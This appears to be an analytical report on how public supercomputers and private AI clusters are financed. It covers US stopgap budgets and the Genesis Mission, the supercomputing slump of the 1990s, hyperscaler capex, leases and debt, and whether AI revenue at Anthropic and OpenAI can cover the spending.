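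On 8 December the House Appropriations Committee introduced another stopgap spending bill, which would last until 19 March 2027. The committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) lists full-year funding for only two of the twelve annual spending bills, those for Congress and for military construction and veterans. The Energy Department would therefore stay at its 2026 funding level for almost half the fiscal year. Smith (2026) reports in *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* that the House had not yet voted that evening and that the Senate wanted a much broader bill. Trapnell (2026) notes in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that federal funding will lapse for the third time in 2026 if the two chambers fail to agree in time.

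The Genesis Mission has continued despite this. A week into the fiscal year, the department announced $159 million in new awards for it (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*), but people will keep asking whether it is while the department's budget is flat.

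Companies have pledged computing time and access to their models, but Gil told Wilkinson that funding still limits what the mission can do. The programme looks likely to survive its first budget fight, but the size of its largest purchase is undecided more than two months into the year in which it was supposed to be funded, so a vendor would find it hard to plan production for the order.

### The slump and recovery of the 1990s

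When the Cold War ended in 1991, American supercomputing lost one of its main justifications. Many people expected federal supercomputers to disappear too, according to Nextgov's *Scalable architectures give supercomputing new life* (1996). Several manufacturers soon failed. Thinking Machines, which had started in 1983 with DARPA's help, had the second-largest share of the computing power on the TOP500 in June 1993, after Cray Research, but went bankrupt in 1994. Cray Computer Corporation, which the designer Seymour Cray had set up after leaving Cray Research, went bankrupt in 1995.

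The American position on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers also fell. In 1993, 16 or 17 of the top 20 were in the United States. The number soon dropped to seven or eight, by the National Research Council's count.

Changes in technology explain more of these events than any collapse in public spending does. Manufacturers had designed special processors for supercomputers and sold them in tiny numbers. By the early 1990s, a machine with hundreds or thousands of cheap, mass-produced microprocessors could do much of the same work for less money. DARPA had encouraged this change by funding dozens of experimental designs, most of which failed commercially. The National Research Council reproduces a list of more than 40 failed ventures, including Thinking Machines and Cray Computer.

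Thinking Machines also made its own mistakes. *Ultracomputers* (Bell, 1992) explains that the company abandoned its original approach, which suited only a few very large problems. Inc.'s *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (1995) blames "emotional decision making" that lasted almost until the end.

The lower American count partly reflects a burst of buying in Japan, which had one or two of the top 20 machines in 1993 and ten in 1994. In December 1996 Nextgov described federal demand as "strong and steady", although agencies were moving away from single purchases worth tens of millions of dollars. Bankruptcies and rankings are only indirect evidence about budgets, so federal spending may still have dipped in the early 1990s, though probably not for long.

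The nuclear weapons programme then helped the American industry to recover. The end of the Cold War had removed one reason to buy supercomputers, but the weapons laboratories had a new reason once nuclear testing stopped. The National Research Council describes the Energy Department's purchases for ASCI as aggressive. In June 1999, Route Fifty's *Tera Rex* described supercomputing as "roaring back" and partly credited clusters that researchers had built from ordinary PCs. In the early 2000s, the United States again had 14 or 15 of the top 20 machines.

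Public money returned too late for many of the companies that had depended on it, and even a large order didn't guarantee survival. Intel's supercomputer division built ASCI Red, the new programme's first machine, but it is also on the list of failures. Cray nearly failed too. DCD's *After the storm the supercomputer that saved Cray* attributes Cray's rescue in the early 2000s to Red Storm, which Sandia ordered to succeed ASCI Red. The government had a supply of supercomputers throughout, but the firms it bought them from changed.

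### Political shocks and business cycles

Elections, deficits and changed missions caused most of these interruptions. An election and a deficit both affected Edinburgh, where a new government said it couldn't afford the promises it had inherited. Elections also delayed the Genesis budget, though Congress might have rejected the $1.2 billion anyway. Changed missions can also raise spending. ASCI followed the end of nuclear testing, and the price of a flagship supercomputer tripled when exascale computing became a national goal.

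Public spending on supercomputers seems only weakly linked to business cycles. The US economy was in recession in 1990–91, 2001, 2007–09 and briefly in 2020. Cray lost its government orders in 2004, during an expansion, and Britain's economy was growing when Labour cancelled the Edinburgh machine. The Energy Department's computing budget nearly doubled and NSF's halved during the same US expansion. Roadrunner and Jaguar arrived during the 2007–09 recession because agencies had committed to them earlier.

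A few cases can't rule out a connection between recessions and public funding for supercomputers, and there may be a delayed one. Recessions reduce tax revenue and increase deficits, and legislatures often respond with cuts several years later. NSF's decline after 2010 could partly be a result of this. With such a delay, public orders may continue through the worst of a downturn, whereas companies can lose revenue and investors as soon as it begins.

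That independence could weaken if governments justify their machines by the promise of AI. Lockwood writes that computing centres now have to adopt an AI mission "if they want to survive". The British government presented the restored Edinburgh machine as part of its plans for AI, and the Genesis Mission exists because of AI. If investors lost faith in AI, legislators might too, and the newer public programmes could lose funding at the same time as the companies. Funding for the weapons laboratories would be safer, because they would still have to certify weapons they can't test.

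## Where the money for AI clusters comes from, and what limits it

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Their plans for 2026 total about $740 billion. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a similar total, nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

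Some of this money goes to things other than AI, and the companies don't consistently report their AI spending separately. MUFG's *Financing the AI Supercycle* (2025), a bank's analysis, estimates the AI share at about 75% for the five largest hyperscalers. That share of $740 billion is $555 billion, or 67 times the yearly budget of the Energy Department's Office of Science.

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $777 billion in 2026, an average of 41% a year, despite a small fall in 2023. Totals for 2026 vary because analysts include different companies and different kinds of payment. FactSet (2026), a financial-data company, gets about $690 billion for five hyperscalers by counting cash payments in each company's fiscal year. It gets close to $800 billion for the calendar year by adding customers' prepayments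 and finance leases, which work much like buying on credit.

The companies have also promised to spend far more in later years. In late October 2026, Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion in future commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet's share is $1.08 trillion, with payments stretching past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). A company generally has to pay what it promised, or pay to get out, even if its revenue falls, whereas an agency's contract for a supercomputer usually depends on later appropriations, as CORAL-2 did.

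### How a company decides to build

A company has a straightforward reason to build a cluster if it expects the revenue to cover the running costs and the cost of capital, which is the yearly return lenders and shareholders require. Suppose it spends $10 billion on chips and servers that last five years. After running costs, it has to earn $2.5 billion a year if its cost of capital is 8%, or $2.8 billion if it is 12%. If the chips are obsolete after three years, it has to earn $3.9 billion a year even at 8%.

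The company's estimate of how long chips stay useful can therefore matter more than the interest rate. FactSet reports that hyperscalers assume five to six years, while critics such as the investor Michael Burry argue for three to four. Rental rates and second-hand prices for Nvidia chips launched three to six years ago have held up well, which supports the hyperscalers' estimate. But computing power is scarce now, and old chips would lose value faster if it weren't.

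In past investment booms, according to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), companies kept building until the return on the next project no longer exceeded the cost of financing it. Companies don't know that return in advance, so they look for customers who will sign long contracts before construction starts. Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have $2.5 trillion of contracted revenue they have yet to earn, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流* (2026), a Chinese summary of later S&P research. Meta has built mainly for its own use, so it has had to rely more on its own forecasts. In July 2026 it was reportedly planning to rent out spare capacity, which would give it another use for clusters it turned out not to need.

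A company can justify building a cluster that won't earn back its cost if it fears falling behind. If the cluster would lose $1 billion but the company expects to lose $3 billion of existing business without it, building is the cheaper choice. Its rivals can reason the same way, and together they may build more than their customers will ever pay for.

### Who can say no

Executives propose large projects and the board approves them. Shareholders can vote out the board or sell their shares, and lenders can ask for a higher interest rate or refuse to lend.

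Founders hold so many of the votes at some of these companies that other shareholders have little say. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held about half the votes at Alphabet through a similar arrangement. Nobody has such control at Microsoft or Amazon, so shareholders there could in principle replace directors who spent too much.

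Meta's shares slid in October 2025 when it warned of much higher expenses, according to The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025). Its capital expenditure was $72 billion in 2025, and by the following spring it still planned to raise that to $125–145 billion for 2026.

But Amazon plans to spend more than any of the others, and its founder has no majority. CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* compares capex with sales. Oracle has the highest ratio at 86%, followed by Meta at 54%, Microsoft at 47%, Alphabet at 46% and Amazon at 25%. Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison owns about 40% of the company, so the two highest ratios belong to companies with a powerful founder. But Alphabet also has powerful founders, and its ratio is almost the same as Microsoft's. Amazon's ratio is low partly because its retail business has large sales and thin margins.

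Founder control probably matters more when investors turn against the spending, since a founder can hold out longer than an ordinary board. But a founder may still give in. Meta cut its costs and capex in 2023, after its share price collapsed in 2022.

Shareholders without votes still affect how much money a company can raise. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on 29 October 2026, the day after it reported its third-quarter results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). After a fall of that size, a company has to sell 14% more shares to raise the same amount. Capital spending was only one possible cause, because Alphabet had also missed analysts' forecasts for both revenue and profit for the first time in almost four years.

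### The corporate budget constraint

Over any period, a company's spending has to satisfy a simple constraint:

capex ≤ operating cash flow + new debt + new equity + cash drawn down

New equity is money from selling shares. Dividends, share buybacks, acquisitions and debt repayments draw on the same funds, so the real limit is lower than the right-hand side. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. When it is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings.

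Alphabet's latest results are a good example. Its capex from July to September 2026 was $51.4 billion, or 121% of its operating cash flow, as Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports. Operating cash flow was therefore about $42.3 billion, which left a gap of $9.1 billion. In the same quarter, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, and $12.4 billion of stock. In billions of dollars:

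51.4 ≤ 42.3 + 28.7 + 12.4 = 83.4

Alphabet had $32 billion left over from the third quarter without drawing on its savings, but it may need most of that soon. To meet its plan for the year, it has to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. If operating cash flow stays the same, that spending will exceed it by $21–31 billion, and the $32 billion would only just cover the high end. The true margin is smaller because Alphabet also pays dividends, and one of its share-selling programmes is mainly meant to cover taxes on employees' stock awards.

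Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the quarter even though it spent more cash than it took in. It pays for a data centre at once, but its accountants spread the cost over the years it uses the centre.

The gap between Alphabet's capex and its operating cash flow will probably grow. The company expects capex above $300 billion in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). At the latest quarter's rate, operating cash flow would be $169 billion a year, and it would have to rise by 77% to cover $300 billion without outside money.

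The other hyperscalers have also used up most or all of their operating cash flow:

| Company | Period | Capex as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Year to May 2026 | 174% |
| Alphabet | July–September 2026 | 121% |
| Microsoft | October–December 2025 | 105%, including finance leases |
| Amazon | Year to March 2026 | 99% |
| Meta | April–June 2026 | 98% |

The figures for Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon come from *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026), and those for Meta come from its July results (Meta, 2026). The periods differ, and a single quarter can mislead because cash flow is seasonal. Still, Meta's position changed quickly. In 2025 it spent only 62% of its operating cash flow on capex and reported using $26.3 billion of the rest to buy back shares, though it had stopped the buybacks by the last quarter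 of that year. A company can cut buybacks before it has to cut clusters, but once the buybacks have stopped, it can't free up any more cash this way.

### Three sources behind "revenue-funded"

The phrase "revenue-funded" covers money from older products, money from AI products, and money that outsiders advance because they expect AI revenue later.

Older products have paid for most of the clusters so far. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Alphabet's Google Services division, which is mostly search and other advertising, brought in $96.3 billion of the company's $127.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter (정, 2026, *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락*). Microsoft relies on business software and cloud services, and Amazon on cloud services and retail. Most of this income would continue if AI products sold badly, though AI also affects the older products. Alphabet's chief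 executive credits it with the fastest growth in search queries in five years.

AI products bring in less, although their revenue is growing quickly. Microsoft has put its AI revenue at more than $37 billion a year, a little over a fifth of its planned capex for 2026, and running costs have to come out of that. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, with an operating profit of $11.1 billion. Demand for AI infrastructure and Google's own AI chips led the growth, but the $30.7 billion also includes ordinary storage and computing.

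Oracle and younger companies rely most on outside investors and lenders. Oracle's operating cash flow of $32 billion covered only 57% of its $55.7 billion capital spending in the year to May 2026. It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity that year, largely to build capacity for OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic still lose money and depend on investors as well as sales. Specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which rent out AI chips, borrow heavily to buy them.

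Investors' money can also appear in a hyperscaler's accounts as ordinary revenue. If OpenAI raises money from investors and uses it to rent a cluster from Oracle, Oracle records a sale. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about $1 trillion, or 40%, of the $2.5 trillion of contracted revenue at the four cloud companies. Much of the operating cash flow that hyperscalers expect therefore depends on whether these two customers can pay, from sales or further fundraising.

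Amazon's operating cash flow was enough to cover nearly all its capex in the year to March 2026, but some of that cash came from AI developers who had raised it from investors. The companies don't publish enough detail to show how much. The share was probably modest in the past because the companies' older businesses are so large, but it will grow if the developers make the payments they have signed contracts for.

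### How leases keep spending off the balance sheet

A hyperscaler can get a data centre without adding the full cost to its balance sheet, the list of what it owns and owes, if another company builds and owns the centre.

The arrangement usually starts with a separate company, which may be a joint venture between the hyperscaler and an investment firm. This company borrows most of the construction cost, often from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. The hyperscaler signs a lease and moves in when the building is ready. It pays rent instead of the purchase price, and the separate company uses the rent to repay its lenders.

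*Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026) explains why the accounts can show so little of this. A hyperscaler records a lease as a liability only when the lease starts, which may be two or three years after signing. It then counts only the initial term, unless it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a chance above 70%. Many new leases have short initial terms because the chips in the data center will need replacing after four to six years, and nobody knows whether the company will want to stay.

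Short leases normally worry lenders, who need many years of rent to recover their money. Hyperscalers often reassure them with a residual value guarantee, which commits the hyperscaler to pay the difference if it leaves early and the building is worth less than an agreed amount. Accounting rules let the hyperscaler keep this guarantee off its balance sheet until a payout is "probable". A company that is likely to renew, but not certain enough to have to count the later rent, can therefore keep both that rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet.

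Meta has used this structure for a venture that owns a new data centre campus in Louisiana. Meta's leases begin in 2029 and commit it to about $12.3 billion of rent over four years, with options to stay for up to 20. Meta also guaranteed the campus a minimum value, which starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. For example, if Meta left after four years, when the guaranteed value had fallen to $25 billion, and the campus was worth $10 billion, it would owe the $15 billion difference on top of the rent. At the end of 2025, Meta had recorded no liability for the guarantee because it judged a payout unlikely.

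At the end of 2025, the five largest American hyperscalers had signed $662 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $231 billion a year earlier, according to Moody's. That was 113% of their existing debt as Moody's measures it, though this somewhat overstates the burden because Moody's did not discount the later payments. FactSet put such commitments at about $820 billion by July 2026. Oracle's commitments run for 15 to 19 years and total almost three times its planned capital spending for the current fiscal year.

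Leasing a building loosens a hyperscaler's budget constraint now by reducing capex, but tightens it later, when the rent reduces operating cash flow. The hyperscaler usually still buys the chips, and FactSet expects computing equipment to make up about 60% of capex in 2026. In an emergency, the company also can't sell a leased building or borrow against it.

### The move from cash flow to debt

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for almost everything with their own money. FactSet calculates that their debt grew by the equivalent of 9% of capex in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. They have also started selling shares. Alphabet's offering in June 2026 was worth $84.75 billion, the largest ever by a listed company, and included $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway.

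Hyperscalers have borrowed faster than analysts expected. In MUFG's December 2025 analysis, their own cash flow covers $1.4 trillion of the $2.9 trillion to be spent on data centres between 2025 and 2028. Outside funding covers the other $1.5 trillion, including only $200 billion of ordinary corporate debt. The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026) reports that American hyperscalers issued $70 billion of debt in 2025 and another $115 billion in the first three months of 2026. This fifteen-month total nearly equals the $200 billion projected for four years, although some of the new debt may have replaced old debt.

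Capex has been growing much faster than the cash available to pay for it. From spring 2023 to early 2026, the five hyperscalers' capex grew 70% a year while their operating cash flow grew 23%, according to trends Epoch AI fitted to their accounts. On those trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI projected that this would happen at Alphabet in early 2027, but Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, at −$5.9 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026).

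If both trends continued after capex reached the level of operating cash flow, outside money and savings would have to cover 28% of capex one year later and 48% after two years. Capex can then grow faster than operating cash flow only while that share keeps rising. If outsiders would pay for no more than a third of capex, it could reach one and a half times operating cash flow, but could then grow no faster than operating cash flow.

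S&P Global Ratings, which judges how likely borrowers are to repay, projects in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (August 2026) that capex at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX will exceed $1.3 trillion in 2027. It expects all six to have negative free operating cash flow (broadly the same as free cash flow) in 2026 and 2027. It doesn't expect a recovery until 2029, and that forecast assumes that revenue growth will speed up and capex growth will slow in 2028.

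S&P Global Market Intelligence, which sells financial data and compiles investment analysts' forecasts, reported in *The Price of Intelligence* that analysts expected five hyperscalers to spend another $5.3 trillion by 2030. It thought the boom was not yet as fragile as the dot-com boom, because companies were paying from cash flow rather than debt, and it named a switch to debt "before returns validate the spending" as the main risk.

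By December, analysts were forecasting this switch. 金融界 reports that the division now estimates $5.8 trillion for 2026–2030 and expects capex to take all of the five companies' operating cash flow over fiscal 2026–2028. After the companies reported their autumn results, analysts raised their capex forecasts for those three years by $189 billion, but their operating cash flow forecasts by only $102 billion. They now expect combined net debt (debt minus cash) to reach $311 billion in fiscal 2027, up from the $231 billion they expected in August.

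That debt is still small for companies of this size, at about a quarter of the $1.3 trillion that S&P Global Ratings expects the larger group to spend in 2027. The forecasts show that the companies will need lenders, but not that they are close to running out of them.

### A ceiling that moves

Oracle has come closest to the limit. On 9 July 2026, S&P Global Ratings lowered the company's credit rating to BBB-, one step above speculative grade, and tied the decision to Oracle's AI spending, PPC Land reported. After a further cut, Oracle could probably still borrow, but from fewer lenders and at higher interest, because many pension funds and insurers restrict how much speculative-grade debt they hold.

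The four larger companies have more room to borrow. FactSet puts the usual thresholds for a downgrade at net debt of 1 to 1.5 times yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Scaling up the latest quarters to a full year roughly puts the four companies' combined operating cash flow at nearly $600 billion, and those earnings should be somewhat higher. They could therefore carry at least $600–900 billion of net debt, compared with the $311 billion that analysts forecast for all five companies in fiscal 2027.

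Leases could take up much of this room. Moody's adds them to debt once they start. Neither Moody's nor Mark Habib of S&P Global Ratings regards the published figures as complete. Habib warned in October that hyperscalers may have further AI debts through guarantees for smaller companies and data-centre projects, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). S&P had no plans to change its ratings at that point, 财联社's *标普：科技巨头，还有大量未披露AI负债* (2026) reports, but Habib said its view could change if people came to see current spending as unsustainable.

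Lenders may already be a little less eager, though demand for Amazon's debt is still strong. Investors offered to buy 2.5 times as much debt as Amazon was selling in a recent $25 billion bond issue, down from 3.2 times in March. By October, investors were selling the bonds of AI infrastructure companies such as CoreWeave because they worried about how much these companies had borrowed. Alvarez (2026), in *Investor sentiment toward hyperscalers and data center infrastructure remains constructive but cautious*, found in June that investors were asking who would bear the losses if a data centre lost its tenant.

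Premise 2 is therefore right that the money for AI clusters can grow with revenue and expected revenue, but there is a limit to what companies can spend too. Oak Ridge and Oracle both ask lenders to finance their machines, and both can borrow only what lenders expect them to repay. Oak Ridge repays from a yearly appropriation that hardly grows, while Oracle repays from sales that it expects to grow quickly. Lenders will therefore lend Oracle much more, as long as they share that expectation.

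A company's spending limit can also change by more than its cash flow does. If a hyperscaler's yearly operating cash flow rises by $10 billion, it can spend that and, at FactSet's thresholds, borrow roughly another $10–15 billion without endangering its credit rating, so its capex that year can rise by $20–25 billion. If operating cash flow falls by $10 billion, a company that has already borrowed up to the threshold has to cut capex by the same $20–25 billion or accept a lower rating.

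## Whether AI revenue can carry the spending

Lenders and shareholders will pay for AI clusters only while they expect customers to cover the cost eventually. Anthropic and OpenAI, the biggest renters of AI computing, had combined revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than five times the level a year earlier. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $1.4 trillion of computing contracts the two have signed, including amounts they may never use. That total equals about thirteen years of their combined revenue at the third-quarter rate.

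### Revenue, profit and cash

Revenue is what customers pay for a company's products. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business. Net profit also accounts for interest, taxes and changes in the value of what the company owns or owes, while cash flow includes only money the company receives or pays out.

A company's operating loss and net loss can differ greatly. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion that quarter. Most of the net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company even though it paid no cash. The operating loss also includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a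 programme that matches employees' donations.

### Counting the same dollar twice

When an AI developer rents a cluster, its payment becomes a cloud company's revenue. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, when its revenue was $11.6 billion. So for every $100 that customers paid Anthropic, about $48 went to its computing suppliers. Adding the suppliers' revenue to Anthropic's counts that $48 twice, giving a total of $148 for the $100 that customers paid.

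OpenAI is a more extreme case because it spends investors' money as well as its customers'. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers. Judging whether AI revenue covers the cost of the clusters requires counting what final customers pay, meaning the people and companies that use AI rather than resell it.

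Revenue is also hard to compare when cloud companies sell the developers' models and keep a share of the price. Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while for some of these sales OpenAI counts only its own share. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) explain in *Adding It Up* that this difference is why reports of OpenAI's annualized revenue fell from about $70 billion to about $50 billion in October, with no change in the business. Investors had scaled up the higher figure to compare it with Anthropic's. Scaling up OpenAI's third-quarter revenue in the same proportion raises it from $10 billion to $14 billion, much closer to Anthropic's.

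### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and owe

| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Signed computing contracts, by AIStockWire's count | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |

The adjusted margins leave out employees' stock awards and, for Anthropic, the donation charges. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion for OpenAI. Stock awards cost OpenAI another $2.6 billion, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026).

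Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, from about 144% in the second. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as attributing its $567 million operating loss mainly to renting $5 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. If long contracts had cut that bill by a third, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion.

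Long contracts carry a different risk. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion over as long as two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That total excludes a further $150–175 billion of expected payments. If Anthropic paid the $895.4 billion evenly over ten years and still needed two dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing, it would need about $180 billion of revenue a year. Its third-quarter revenue, annualized, is about $68 billion.

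Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing than its customers have committed to pay it. AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion of non-cancellable computing contracts, although Anthropic could leave some of them if a supplier seriously broke the terms. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Most business customers pay for what they use, and many can stop with little or no notice.

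Anthropic has time to increase its revenue enough to cover its spending commitments. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its stock-market listing in November raised another $81 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

But the risk extends to Anthropic's landlords, which borrow to build what Anthropic has promised to rent. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

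OpenAI's position is weaker. On the adjusted measure, it lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $1.50 in the second. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company expects to use $45 billion of cash this year and has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate. The cancellation costs for most of its computing contracts are not publicly known.

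OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. Annualized revenue projects a recent period's sales over a full year, so if sales rise during a quarter, it can reach $50 billion by the end even though the quarter's revenue was only $10 billion. If OpenAI's annualized revenue stays at $50 billion, its fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third. Quarterly revenue would not show the stall until early 2027.

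### How much revenue one year of spending needs

The four largest hyperscalers will spend about $555 billion on AI in 2026, if three-quarters of their planned capex is for AI. Suppose that $333 billion of this (60%) buys chips, servers and networking, and that the other $222 billion buys buildings and power equipment that last 20 years. Suppose also that lenders and shareholders require a return of 10% a year. The owner then has to recover the cost of each asset in equal yearly amounts, like the payments on a loan:

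yearly amount = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>)

Here r is the required return and n is the asset's life in years. The example adds running costs of 5% of the purchase price, or $28 billion a year. At the ratio of power to hardware cost that Pilz and colleagues project for 2030, $333 billion of hardware would draw about 15 gigawatts. At $80 per megawatt-hour, electricity would account for roughly $10 billion of the annual running costs.

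| Life of chips | Chips and servers | Buildings and power | Running costs | Revenue the clusters need | Revenue needed from final customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $134bn | $26bn | $28bn | $188bn a year | about $375bn a year |
| 5 years | $88bn | $26bn | $28bn | $142bn a year | about $285bn a year |
| 7 years | $68bn | $26bn | $28bn | $122bn a year | about $245bn a year |

Final customers have to pay for more than the clusters, because developers also have staff, sales and other costs. The last column doubles the one before it because in the second quarter Anthropic took in slightly more than two dollars for each dollar it spent on computing, and made a small operating profit.

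The clusters need a third more revenue if the chips last three years instead of five, and 14% less if they last seven. Raising the required return from 10% to 15% adds $21 billion a year to the revenue needed with five-year chips, less than half of what shortening the chips' life to three years adds.

The example also assumes that owners sell all of a cluster's capacity from the day they pay for it. But construction takes time, and a year's delay would add 10% to the cost they have to recover.

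### How long AI chips stay useful

Chips rarely wear out before companies want to replace them, as the evidence collected in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) shows. In a cluster at NCSA, the Illinois centre that ran Blue Waters, operators had to replace six of 1,056 Nvidia cards, an annual rate of 0.36% for one model and 0.82% for its successor. The often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from a Meta training run and counts interruptions, many of which need only a restart.

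Cloud companies also keep chips in service for a long time. Google Cloud switched off its last P100s in September 2026, ten years after Nvidia launched them, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. Individual chips serve for less time than this, because companies keep buying a model for years after its launch. A V100 that Microsoft bought in 2020 would have served for only five years.

A company spreads the cost of its chips over the years it assumes they will last, which is called depreciation, so that assumption affects its reported profit. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses over four years but only $5,000 a year over eight. The longer assumption raises reported profit even though the chip and its price are the same. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers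 from six years to five because AI was changing so quickly, while Meta, which buys similar equipment, lengthened its own to five and a half in the same month.

Michael Burry, the investor who argues for shorter depreciation periods, estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. That is $59 billion a year, about half the combined annual operating profit of Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses at their third-quarter rate. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. Rajgopal points out that an old chip can still work even if the accounts misstated its value or it never earned enough to justify buying it.

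Zeoli thinks both sides are arguing about the wrong number, because a chip earns most of its money early. Suppose a $40,000 chip brings in $16,000 after running costs in its first year, then $12,000, $8,000, $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000. The company spreads the chip's cost evenly over six years, at $6,667 a year, so it reports a profit of $9,333 in the first year and losses in the last three. If the company requires a 10% return, the chip was a bad investment from the start, because its future earnings were worth only about $36,900 at purchase. A company that doubles its fleet every year or so always has mostly young chips, so its profits will look healthy until growth slows.

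How fast rents fall therefore matters at least as much as when the company switches the chip off. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per dollar improved 1.36-fold a year. If rents for older chips fell at that pace, by about 26% a year, the hyperscalers' 2026 clusters would need $194 billion of revenue in their first year even if the chips lasted five years, which is more than in the three-year case with steady rents. Keeping the chips for seven years would lower the figure by only about $11 billion, because they would earn little by the end.

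FactSet found that rents have so far held up much better than that. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to pay high prices for short-term computing even after taking all of the first Colossus, which was nearly two years old by then. But rents would probably fall quickly if companies finished many clusters at about the same time.

### Comparing the requirement with actual revenue

Most of the revenue in late 2026 comes from clusters that companies paid for in 2025 or earlier, so 2025 spending is the fairer comparison. By the same three-quarters rule, the four largest hyperscalers spent about $308 billion on AI that year. If chips last five years and rents stay steady, final customers would have to pay about $157 billion a year to cover that spending.

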